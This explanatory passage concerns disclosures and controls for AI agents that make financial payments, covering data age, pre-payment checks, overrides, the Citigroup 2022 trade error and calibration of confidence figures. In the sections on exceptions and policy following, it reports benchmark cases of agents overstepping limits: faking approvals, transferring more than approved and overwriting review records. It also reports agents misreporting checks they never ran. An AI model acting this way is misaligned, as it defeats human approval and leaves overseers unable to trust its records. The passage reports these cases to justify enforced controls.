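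Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has proposed a broader standard for AI financial products. It would require a product to disclose transaction fees and get the user's approval before carrying out a task. If a transaction has several components, the product should show each one as well as the total. It should also give more detail when an action is harder to reverse.

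The total matters most when part of the cost doesn't look like a fee. If a bank charges 10 euros for a foreign transfer but converts 180,000 euros at a rate 1% worse than the market rate, the transfer costs 1,810 euros. A disclosure that lists only the 10-euro fee would be accurate but misleading.

### What to report about the data

For each fact that could change the decision, the disclosure should give its value, its source and how the agent obtained it. The method matters because a balance from the bank's own interface is more reliable than one the agent read from a scanned statement. Open web searches are riskier still. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search agents, describes web evidence that mixes stale and current values, different reporting periods and different definitions of the same measure.

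Where sources conflict, the disclosure should show each value, since the agent may have chosen the wrong one. In the example, the invoice and the supplier file both give the new account number, while last year's payments went to the old one. But if a clerk updated the file because of a letter from the same criminal who sent the invoice, the file doesn't independently confirm the new number. An approver can notice this only if the disclosure shows that the file entry came from the letter.

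Gaps need an entry of their own too, such as "No call-back on record".

A model's training data does not count as a current source. Training ends months before anyone uses the model, so the data can't supply today's exchange rate, and recalled figures usually come without a date or a document that an approver could check. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, found that current models sometimes rely on recall where the task calls for retrieval, for example by trying to open web addresses that none of their searches had returned. A simple rule is to treat any current figure without a retrieval record as missing, which also makes invented figures easier to catch.

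### Four times for every value

Establishing how old a value is for a live action requires four timestamps: when the value took effect, when it became public, when the agent read it and when the action runs. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fund manager whose appointment takes effect on 23 December but becomes public on 25 December. Someone relying on published information on the 24th could not have used the appointment, although it was already in force.

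The treasury agent read the cash balance 19 hours before the payment, but the balance is older than that. Suppose the times are these:

- The balance was correct at the bank at 17:00 on Monday.
- The bank published it at 19:00.
- The agent read it at 20:00.
- The payment is due to run at 15:00 on Tuesday.

Data age is the time from when the value was true at its source until the action. A value from 17:00 yesterday is 22 hours old if the payment goes out at 15:00 today, and 24 hours old if the approvers take until 17:00 to agree. The disclosure should therefore show the times themselves, and the payment system should recalculate the age when it releases the payment.

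Separating the time of the reading from the time of the data also shows whether reading the balance again would help. If the bank publishes balances only once a day, an agent that reads the balance again at 14:59 on Tuesday will get Monday's figure. The data are still 22 hours old even though the reading is a minute old. The company would need to request a live balance or subtract the payments it has made since Monday evening.

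A freshly read value can also be wrong. If a criminal has changed the bank details in the supplier file, an agent that reads the file one second before the payment will retrieve the criminal's account number. For bank details, the disclosure therefore needs both the date the agent read them and the date they were last changed, because a recent change is a warning sign.

### Setting a maximum age

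The maximum age of a value depends on how fast it can change and how much change the decision can tolerate. Suppose the company wants to keep at least 50,000 euros in its account. The payment would leave 80,000, so the balance can be wrong by 30,000 before the decision changes. If the account can lose 5,000 euros an hour, the maximum age is

30,000 ÷ 5,000 = 6 hours.

At 22 hours, the agent's figure is much too old. An hourly rate also misses large single payments. If the company paid 95,000 euros in wages on Tuesday morning, the account holds only 165,000 euros and can't cover the invoice.

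Prices need a different calculation because they can move either way, and random movements grow roughly with the square root of time. Say a fund plans to buy shares worth 1 million euros and can tolerate a price change of 0.1%, or 1,000 euros. If the share's daily movements have a standard deviation of 2% and the trading day lasts 390 minutes, the price will stay within that tolerance about 95% of the time as long as

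1.96 × 2% × √(*t* ÷ 390) ≤ 0.1%,

where *t* is the age of the price in minutes. The answer is about a quarter of a minute, or 15 seconds. Doubling the tolerance allows four times the age, which is still only a minute. Real prices also jump more often than this formula assumes, so even these limits may be generous.

Nobody can read a disclosure properly in 15 seconds. The fund can avoid the problem by asking the approver to accept a price limit instead of an exact price, for example to buy at no more than 50.05 euros when the price is 50. The exchange then enforces the limit when the order executes, so the price in the disclosure can safely be several minutes old.

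A company could turn such calculations into a table of its own. The limits below are illustrative, not an industry standard:

| Data | Maximum age when the action runs | If the data are older |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | 15 seconds | Use a limit price |
| Bank's exchange-rate quote | Until the quote expires | Request a new quote |
| Cash balance in the example | 6 hours | Get a live balance |
| Supplier's bank account | Compare again at release | Stop if it differs from the approved one |
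| Loan applicant's credit report | 30 days | Order a new report |

### The check just before execution

Data can change while an approver reviews a payment, so software has to check the data again just before it releases the payment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 16 computing operations, such as deleting files and granting access rights. None involved money, but payments have the same timing problem.

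The simplest method tested for a single record is a version check, which blocks the action if the record has changed since the agent read it. A condition check tests whether the facts that made the action safe still hold. If a clerk adds a harmless note to the supplier's file after approval, a version check stops the payment, while a condition check allows it if the bank account is unchanged. In the scripted trials, both methods blocked every unsafe action their designers had planned for, but the version check also blocked 80% of the harmless cases, while the condition check blocked none.

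That makes the condition check look better, but it catches only the hazards someone thought to include. It missed all five that the designers had deliberately left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, while the version check caught three. A company making a 180,000-euro payment can tolerate some false alarms and should probably use both checks, but for thousands of small payments, needless stops may cost more than they save.

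As with cumulative limits, the check and the action have to happen as one step. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the write that followed, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check at all. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe. Random timing is a fair model of ordinary office work, but a criminal with access to the supplier file can choose when to change it, so the 45.5% figure is the better guide for fraud.

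A payment that leaves the company can't always meet this standard, because the supplier file and the bank's systems are separate. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) points out that a final check shortens the unprotected interval before the action but doesn't remove it. An agent can also update its data and keep its old plan. If it updates the balance to 165,000 euros but still plans to send 180,000, the disclosure will show a current balance and a payment that will fail. The software therefore has to test the plan again when it updates the balance.

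Models are an unreliable source for the version numbers that these checks use. In one variant, Zheng and colleagues let each model supply the version it expected, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the surrounding software recorded the version instead, there were no unsafe actions. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably, but having the software record the data's version and when it was read adds almost no overhead.

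The way the software reports a blocked action also affects whether a model tries it again. Models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when the software told them only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the software told them which condition had failed and its current value.

Offering the agent a checking tool may not be enough. In *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconcile invoices, settlements and other accounting documents, access to a tool helped little. Forcing the model to take feedback from the ledger was the only change that substantially improved its balance sheets.

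### How agents handle stale and conflicting financial data

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) is the closest test to the treasury example. It simulates an agent that must decide whether to ship goods while a customer's card payment is still pending. The agent can consult four systems: the payment processor, the ledger, the company's order system and the bank feed. Messages to these systems arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all, so their data often conflicts. The agent can also query an authoritative source, which returns "unknown" until the payment has succeeded or failed. If the agent waits too long and the goods don't leave by the deadline, the customer cancels.

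Sharma first ran nine hand-written strategies on 321 tasks, five times each, for a total of 14,445 episodes. He scored them by the money the merchant lost compared with a reference strategy that knew how the pending payment would end. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | Correct in a single run | Correct in all five runs | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of the four systems | 33.5% | 16.2% | $229.06 |
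| Observe and act in a loop, without a language model | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128.19 |
| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 |
| Wait for the authoritative source before any irreversible action | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 |

Majority voting did badly because the systems' errors were not independent. Several systems could be waiting for the same outcome, or a missing message could leave one permanently out of date. Shipping at the first sign of payment has respectable accuracy only because most payments succeed. Sharma built 45 pairs of tasks in which all four systems looked identical at the moment of decision, although one payment would later succeed and the other fail. On those pairs, shipping at the first sign of payment lost $253.53 on average, more than any other strategy.

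Language models did better than these results might suggest. Sharma tested three Gemini models on 86 episodes each. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was right in 93.0% of episodes. The waiting strategy was right equally often on the same episodes, but its average loss was $6.30, compared with $13.99 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models consulted the authoritative source in 99.6% of episodes and acted irreversibly before the outcome existed in only 0.4%. But the sample is small, and the instructions stated that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one. A treasury agent may not be given that information, and it may have no authoritative source to consult.

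Agents seem worse at noticing that time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations generated from 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from earlier data or by fetching new data. The researchers varied the time since the last message and asked people which response was right. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, no model exceeded 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Newer models may do better, and additional training on such cases helped, but a company doesn't need to rely on either, because ordinary software can calculate the data's age and force a new reading when it is too old.

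In the BuySideFlow study, agents answered investment research questions from a financial database as of a given date. Experts audited 900 runs, of which 380 produced the correct result. In 193 of those 380 (50.8%), the agent broke a timing rule, for example by using current data instead of data for the given date. The tasks were historical, and an agent making a live trade can't use figures from the future. But a live agent that confuses the end of a reporting period with the publication date will still misstate the age of its data, and a correct result won't reveal the error.

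None of these tests measures how often agents lose real money through stale data, and many benchmarks aren't designed to detect the problem. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that some trading tests filter the data by date before the agent sees them, so the agent never has to keep track of time. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, benchmarks may count an irreversible payment as correct even if the information behind it later proves stale. A company can test for this problem in a copy of its own systems by changing a balance or a supplier's account after the agent has read it, then counting how many payments still go through.

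## Reporting policy checks, exceptions and overrides

The disclosure also needs to list each company rule that applies to the payment and the result of checking the payment against it, because the approver can't tell from accurate figures alone whether the rules allow the payment.

### From a written rule to a check

A company's payment rules are usually sentences in a document, such as "payments above 100,000 euros require two approvers". Before software can test a payment against that sentence, someone has to specify:

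- *Inputs:* the amount and currency from the outgoing order, and the approvals from the approval system.
- *Condition:* the amount is at most 100,000 euros, or two different people have approved this order.
- *Version:* the wording in force when the payment runs, for example version 7.
- *Result:* pass, fail or not run.

Writing out the condition shows that the sentence doesn't specify how to treat a payment in dollars, or whether the person who prepared the payment can be one of the two approvers. An experienced clerk would make a sensible guess, but software needs an answer in advance.

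The policy version matters because an agent may look up an outdated rule. *TRACE* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an employee pays a consultant's invoice on an agent's advice. Auditors then point out that, since a policy update in October, such invoices above $25,000 have needed the procurement department's approval. In a simulated case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), the policy the agent read stated that amendments were in a separate change log. The agent never opened the log and applied a superseded version. Of 36 runs, 15 were harmful.

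Language models can translate written rules into checks, but the results need testing. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a model to extract rules from the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. After automatic tests, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules had to be repaired or rejected. For instance, the model turned an instruction to authenticate a customer before any action into a rule that also blocked the lookups needed for authentication. A similar mistake in treasury would be a rule against contacting a supplier until someone has confirmed its bank details, which would block the call-back needed to confirm them.

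The rules that survived cut the share of the agent's record-changing actions that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. In a separate banking test, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. The rule blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. It would block a new supplier's first invoice for the same reason, which is acceptable if someone is available to check the account and release the payment.

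### What to report instead of "all checks passed"

The statement "all checks passed" can be true when the software ran only two of five checks. It also omits which versions the software used and what evidence it had. Even when all five checks pass, the result can be misleading if each check covers only one payment, as with the thirty payments of 6,000 euros. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists this type of violation under cumulative sums. The running total therefore needs its own line.

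A template in *ESCROW* (2026) for agents that audit documents requires each check to state the rule it enforces, the tools it calls, how it records the result and when to skip it. A payment disclosure can follow a similar pattern. This is how it might look for the 180,000-euro invoice on Tuesday afternoon, with invented version numbers and two extra rules:

| Rule and version | Evidence | Result |
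|---|---|---|
| Two approvers above 100,000 euros (version 7) | Order for 180,000 euros; no approvals yet | Fail |
| Call-back after a change of bank details (version 4) | Account changed six days ago; no call to the supplier in the call log since then | Fail |
| No payments to anyone on a sanctions list (version 2) | Supplier and its bank compared with today's lists; no match | Pass |
| At least 50,000 euros left in the account (version 3) | Latest balance is 22 hours old; the maximum is 6 hours | Not run |

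The software therefore holds the payment. To release it, someone has to call the supplier on a number the company had on file before the change, the agent has to get a live balance, and two people have to approve. The approvals should come last so that both approvers know the outcome of the call. The invoice is due on Friday, so the company has three days to make the call without paying late.

A failed check and a check that didn't run both hold the payment, and it is dangerous to treat a check that didn't run as a pass. The two cases have different remedies. For example, if the call log is offline, the software can't verify whether anyone called the supplier, so the company needs to restore the log before it contacts the supplier again.

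The software that runs the checks should also record the results, because agents sometimes report checks they never ran. Yu, Kim and Choi's system takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

### Fixed checks and model judgements

Checks against spending limits and lists of approved payees are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. Sanctions screening is partly deterministic. Software can compare a name with a list exactly, but a name can have several spellings and different companies can share it, so a person often has to decide whether a possible match is real.

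A model can help assess whether an invoice is genuine by comparing its layout, wording and order numbers with those of earlier invoices. This may reveal something that no rule covers, but it can also miss a good forgery, especially if the forger has a real invoice to copy. The disclosure should therefore state what the model compared and found, such as "no differences from the supplier's last 14 invoices", separately from the list of passes and fails. An approver who sees "invoice check: pass" next to "sanctions check: pass" may give both the same weight.

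Some tasks that seem to need a model's judgement only need arithmetic. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. One rule allowed customers to withdraw from a loan within 14 days, so the agents had to count the days between calendar dates. They handled 67–71% of these cases correctly, compared with 100% or close to it on most other rules.

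Huyut also added a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block an action. The reviewer reduced overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, but accuracy on the 14-day rule stayed at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer made the same counting errors. As with data age, ordinary software should do this arithmetic, including calculating how long ago a supplier's bank account changed.

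A model is more useful as a checker when a rule depends on what someone said. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave a checking model the whole conversation between an airline's agent and a customer. Across three agent models, the share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

### The AESP protocol's eight checks

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, sets out a complete checking algorithm for agents that pay in crypto assets. The owner gives the agent one or more policies, each with its own conditions. For each policy, the software tests a proposed payment in a fixed order:

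1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within the permitted hours.
3. The recipient's address is on the approved list, if the list has any entries.
4. The policy permits the blockchain.
5. The policy permits the type of operation.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the policy requires a review of the first one.
7. The remaining balance is at or above the minimum.
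8. The daily, weekly and monthly totals stay within budget. The software reserves the amount in the same step, so two payments can't use the same remaining budget.

If a payment fails a check under one policy, the software moves on to the next policy. If the payment passes all eight checks under any one policy, the software approves it automatically. If no policy allows the payment, the software refers it to the owner, who by default has 30 minutes to respond.

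The most permissive policy therefore determines the outcome. Suppose the treasury agent worked under two such policies. One allows payments of up to 200,000 euros to approved accounts, and the other, meant for emergencies, allows up to 250,000 euros to any account. The 180,000-euro payment fails the first policy at step 3 because nobody has approved the new account. If the payment meets the emergency policy's other conditions, it still goes out without anyone seeing it.

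Wang chose this design deliberately. Each policy grants a permission, such as paying one supplier up to a limit, and an agent with several policies has all of their permissions. The owner is responsible for ensuring that no policy is too broad, and has to confirm with a fingerprint or face scan before raising a budget or clearing the list of approved addresses. This works for permissions but not for prohibitions such as the call-back rule, which has to apply whichever permission the agent uses. A company should therefore test such rules separately and stop the payment if any of them fails.

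Step 6 covers only the agent's first payment under a policy, not its first payment to each recipient. Once the agent has paid one supplier, this check won't stop a first payment to a criminal's account.

Software that prepares a disclosure should run every check it can and report all the failures. Stopping at the first failure is efficient but produces a poor disclosure. If the company has only the first policy, with a limit of 100,000 euros, the payment fails at step 1 and the software never checks the account. The reviewer learns that the payment is large, which she may already have expected, but not that the account is unapproved.

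Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. The paper describes a test with 1,500 simulated requests but reports no results yet.

### Who can resolve an exception

A clerk can resolve the missing call-back by calling the supplier, after which the software reruns the check and it passes. Alternatively, a manager can waive the rule and pay without a call. The payment can be the same either way, so the record has to show which one happened.

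The company should decide in advance who can waive each rule. It might let the treasurer waive the minimum balance for a day. Only someone senior who had no part in changing the supplier's bank details should waive the call-back. No single approver can waive the two-approver rule, because that person could then approve the action alone.

Nobody in the company can waive a sanctions match. A compliance officer can establish that a match is false, such as when two companies share a name, but if it is real, the company needs permission from the authorities to proceed. Suspected money laundering limits who can see the exception. In Huyut's simulated bank, as under EU law, staff who report a suspicion must not tell the customer about the report. The compliance team receives the full disclosure, and the customer gets a neutral message.

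The agent should not waive its own exceptions, because the control depends on a second person. Agents do try to bypass required approvals. In one test in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the model Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that nobody had given, then submitted a regulatory return without the chief financial officer's signature. In another, it ran an approval command from an account that had no authority to approve. After its fourth reminder to continue, it used an emergency option to carry out the forbidden action.

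*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) measured how often agents made payments or took other financial actions without the required approval. In nine simulated banking tasks, agents needed approval for the specific action and amount. When agents went ahead with the action, Gemini 4 Argon broke this requirement in 17 of 64 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In 31 of the 41 violations, the agent had no prior approval, and in the other ten it used the wrong amount. One Gemini agent had approval to transfer only $43,650. It read that its request for a higher amount was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway.

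A payment system can prevent this by refusing any order that lacks a matching approval from an account the agent can't use. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do, and to back up written instructions with technical approval gates.

When someone resolves an exception, the software should add an entry and leave the original hold in place. Agents are not careful about this. In one Bank-World task, they replaced an existing review note in 31 of 32 attempts and lost a fact about the earlier review. An agent that changes an exception's status from "held" to "approved" would destroy evidence in the same way. For the treasury payment, the entries might instead read:

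| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:05 | Payment held: no call-back on record |
| Wednesday 10:20 | Clerk called the supplier on the number on file since 2023; supplier confirmed the new account |
| Wednesday 10:25 | Call-back check repeated: pass |
| Wednesday 11:00 and 11:40 | First and second approvals |

### Citigroup's trade of May 2022

A hold is useful only if a person in a hurry can't click it away. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader had entered 58 million as the number of index units, each worth about $7,684, instead of as the dollar value. The trader then checked another field that should have shown the basket's value, but its data feed was unavailable. The software used a default price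 of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected amount.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader could dismiss them all unread by clicking "Override soft warnings". One soft block, at the bottom of the list, concerned the basket's total value, which was thousands of times the $100 million threshold. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the software could not find the total.

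The trader clicked the button, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the roughly $196 billion left after the hard blocks had stopped $248 billion. Later controls blocked or suspended most of that. A monitoring desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders but didn't escalate them. The trader noticed the error and cancelled about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges. It lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

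A block, unlike a warning, takes the decision away from the person who may have just made the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same kind of block in London would have cancelled the whole order.

Still, a $4 billion block would let through a mistaken sale of $3 billion, more than 50 times what the trader intended. Firms have to set such blocks high because nobody on the desk can override them for a legitimate large trade. A company can catch smaller mistakes with a hold that applies at a much lower amount and that only a second person can release. The failed calculation should also have caused a hold, since the software could not check whether the basket was within the limit.

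### Overrides in both directions

An override to proceed needs a reason, a named person and an expiry. For the treasury payment, it might read: "The supplier's office is closed until Monday, and our factory will stop without Friday's delivery. The finance director accepts the risk of paying without a call-back, for this invoice and this account only, until Friday at 17:00." "Urgent" would not be a sufficient reason, because criminals who send false invoices often invent a deadline.

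Another Citigroup control shows why the expiry matters. The firm's trading system suspended an order once the share's price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised this limit to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the May 2022 trade, and the FCA found that the 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders. If the change had expired in, say, June 2020, staff would have had to decide whether to renew it.

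Changing a limit in this way effectively overrides the old limit for every later action it would have stopped, so the change should need at least as much authority as a single override. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed one trading limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

An approver can also override the checks by stopping a payment that passed them all, perhaps because she knows that the supplier closes in August and never sends invoices then. Any approver should be able to do this easily, since a day's delay usually costs much less than a payment to a criminal. Each stop still needs a reason, a name and a review date, or a genuine supplier may go unpaid with nobody responsible for sorting it out. Several stops for the same reason suggest that the company is missing a rule.

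The software should attach the stop to the invoice and the payee as well as the order. Otherwise, an agent still assigned to pay the invoice can create a new order, which will pass every check as the first one did.

### How well agents follow written policy

In benchmarks published in 2026, agents followed written policy in from under a quarter to about 90% of cases, depending largely on the model and how much each test required at once. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, 12 of them in finance and accounting, set at fictional companies. Each company had a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the researchers changed details such as approval thresholds between tasks so that agents couldn't rely on memory. Software checked the agents' files, emails and other records against about 13 requirements per task, including bans on certain actions.

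The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials, and most configurations of leading models scored below 25%. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top scores. Some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result, which is a good reason to let software enforce the result.

Bank-World tested four newer models on 50 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The models fully completed 34–55% of the tasks given as a single assignment, and 36.5–44% of those in which a simulated colleague supplied information and changed instructions. In one task, they charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, did part of the grading, but Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts and agreed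 on about 98% of the overall results.

Huyut's agents did much better, handling 87–92% of 3,120 cases correctly. Their manual had only 1,746 words, and most cases depended on one or two rules. The difference from the HANDBOOK.md results is smaller than it looks, because an agent that met each of 13 independent requirements 92% of the time would meet all 13 only about 34% of the time. A payment that must satisfy a dozen rules is more like the HANDBOOK.md test than Huyut's.

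Huyut also found that the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. One model's score ranged from 82.1% when it had to search for the relevant policy to 93.6% when a reviewer checked its actions. A company therefore needs to test the agent in the setup it will use.

An audit should score the agent's steps as well as the outcome. Huyut reports that in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers regulated customer service, 80.1% of the runs that reached the right outcome had broken a required procedure. Similarly, a treasury agent might pay the right supplier without making a required call-back, but repeatedly skipping that check could eventually lead it to pay a fraudster.

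## Stating confidence and what is not known

A policy check can establish that nobody has called the supplier to confirm the new account, but until somebody does, the agent can only estimate the probability that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent may therefore add to its disclosure that it is "95% confident" in the payment.

### Confident of what

The approver can't use that figure without knowing what it refers to. It could mean that the agent read the invoice correctly, that the company owes the money, or that the money will reach the supplier. For the 180,000-euro invoice, at least three propositions have to be true, and a better disclosure would give a probability for each. With made-up figures:

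- The invoice matches the order: 98%.
- The new bank account is the supplier's: 95%.
- Company policy permits the payment once two people approve it: 99%.

If the three are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92.

An approver who takes the agent's 95% confidence in the account to cover the whole payment expects errors 5% of the time, when the agent's own figures imply 8%. Reporting only a combined figure of 92% would be more honest but less useful, because the approver couldn't see that most of the doubt concerns the account, which a phone call can settle. If the call raises confidence in the account to 99.9%, the combined figure rises to about 97%.

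Independence often fails. A forged invoice can make two of the propositions false at once, since it matches no real order and names a criminal's account. When errors coincide like this, they spoil fewer payments than the same number of errors spread out, so the true figure is above 0.92. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*:

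Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Their extreme example is two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

For the invoice, this hardly matters, because the combined probability lies between 0.92 and 0.95 however the errors overlap. But if a task has 20 steps and each is right 97% of the time, multiplying gives 54%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. A company that wants to know how often long tasks succeed should count the tasks that succeed instead of multiplying. Lin and colleagues found that steps were positively correlated when agents carried out simulated household tasks, which made the result of multiplying too low. If an agent's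 overall figure is far too high, the more likely cause is that its figures for the individual steps are wrong.

*DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to state their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer. A treasury agent could be almost certain it copied an account number correctly from a letter but have little evidence that the letter is genuine.

### Calibration and its measures

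A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the statement proves right. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *Y* be 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent is calibrated if

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that it uses. Suppose the agent marks 200 payments as 97% certain. If it is calibrated, the company should expect 6 errors. If only 91% are right, there are 18, three times as many as the disclosures led approvers to expect. Bad luck would almost never produce 18 errors at a true error rate of 3%, but it would produce 10 or more about one time in twelve. Two hundred payments are therefore enough to tell 97% from 91%, but not from 95%.

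Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. It sorts statements into bins by stated confidence, then averages the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of statements in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here all 200 payments fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.91 − 0.97| = 0.06. The result can change with the choice of bins, which is one reason to report the Brier score as well:

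Brier score = (1 ÷ *n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)².

At 97%, each correct payment adds 0.0009 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9409. The average is 0.086, and lower is better.

An agent that marks every payment 91% has a perfect ECE of zero, but its figures don't help anyone decide which payments to review. Its Brier score is 0.082, barely better than before. Suppose another agent gives 20 of the payments a confidence of 20% and the other 180 a confidence of 99%, and 16 of the 20 and 2 of the 180 turn out to be wrong. Its ECE is also close to zero, but its Brier score is 0.026, and a reviewer who checks only the 20 low-confidence payments finds 16 of the 18 errors. Researchers often measure how well scores separate right from wrong with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

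In *CredWise* (2026), recalibrating a credit model's default probabilities on real loans cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.059 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. The recalibrated model was still only slightly better than giving every applicant the average default rate, which would have had a Brier score of 0.133. Poor calibration still does harm in lending, because software often converts the probability into a label. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.117 in its own credit model, against a limit of 0.05, and warns that the error carries over into the risk band the loan officer sees.

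An agent can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on risky payments. Suppose it states 97% confidence in each of 10,000 payments, and 300 are wrong. If 100 payments go to recently changed accounts and 30 of those are wrong, the agent is right only 70% of the time on that group. The company should therefore measure calibration separately for changed accounts, first payments and other risky groups.

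### Where the figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, but models tend to give high, round numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when the user had given the answer, but up to 60% when the model had. An agent asked how confident it is in a payment order it has just drafted is rating its own answer.

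Software can instead read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token, though some developers don't let customers see these values. In a method from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model starts a confidence figure with "0." and the software averages the ten digits that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 9 a probability of 80% and 8 a probability of 20%, and each digit counts as the middle of its range (0.95 and 0.85), the confidence is 0.93. Token probabilities for the account number itself would mainly measure whether the model is copying it correctly, so they could be close to 100% even for a number on a forged invoice.

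Repeated sampling runs the same question through the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. This reveals mistakes that vary between attempts but misses those the model makes every time. For example, an agent that reads the same forged letter five times will probably return the same account number each time. For a long task, the agent has to repeat the whole task, and the runs are hard to compare. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while identical requests can return different results if the data have changed between them.

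A separately trained estimator is another program, often much smaller than the agent's model, that learns from past cases which signs go with errors. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies this approach to an agent's whole run instead of only its final answer. The company needs past cases with known outcomes to train the estimator, which is least reliable on cases unlike them, such as a new type of fraud.

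*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A disclosure should therefore name the method behind its confidence figure. Long tasks make every method harder to trust. When Lin and colleagues tested agents on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run, which is about when a treasury agent asks for approval.

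### Measurements on financial tasks

The closest test to the treasury example is in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC (2026). It compared several confidence signals for two models that extracted fields such as amounts and dates from public collections of invoices and advertising orders. The models' stated confidence and repeated sampling had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.74. A separately trained estimator reached 0.90 to 0.99 by checking whether the text was legible, whether the value was where that field usually appears, and whether it passed rules such as net plus tax equals gross. The estimator also outputs reasons for each score, such as an unfamiliar layout or a different reading from a second model.

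The difference determines how much work a company can automate. A company that accepts errors in up to 10% of automatically approved fields can approve 0.1–7.0% of fields using the models' own signals, or 49–72% using the full system. Ten per cent is far too many errors for payments. At a limit of 5%, the full system can approve 28% of fields in the collection of real invoices. The documents contained no bank account numbers with check digits, so the results provide little evidence about the account number, the field that matters most in the 180,000-euro payment.

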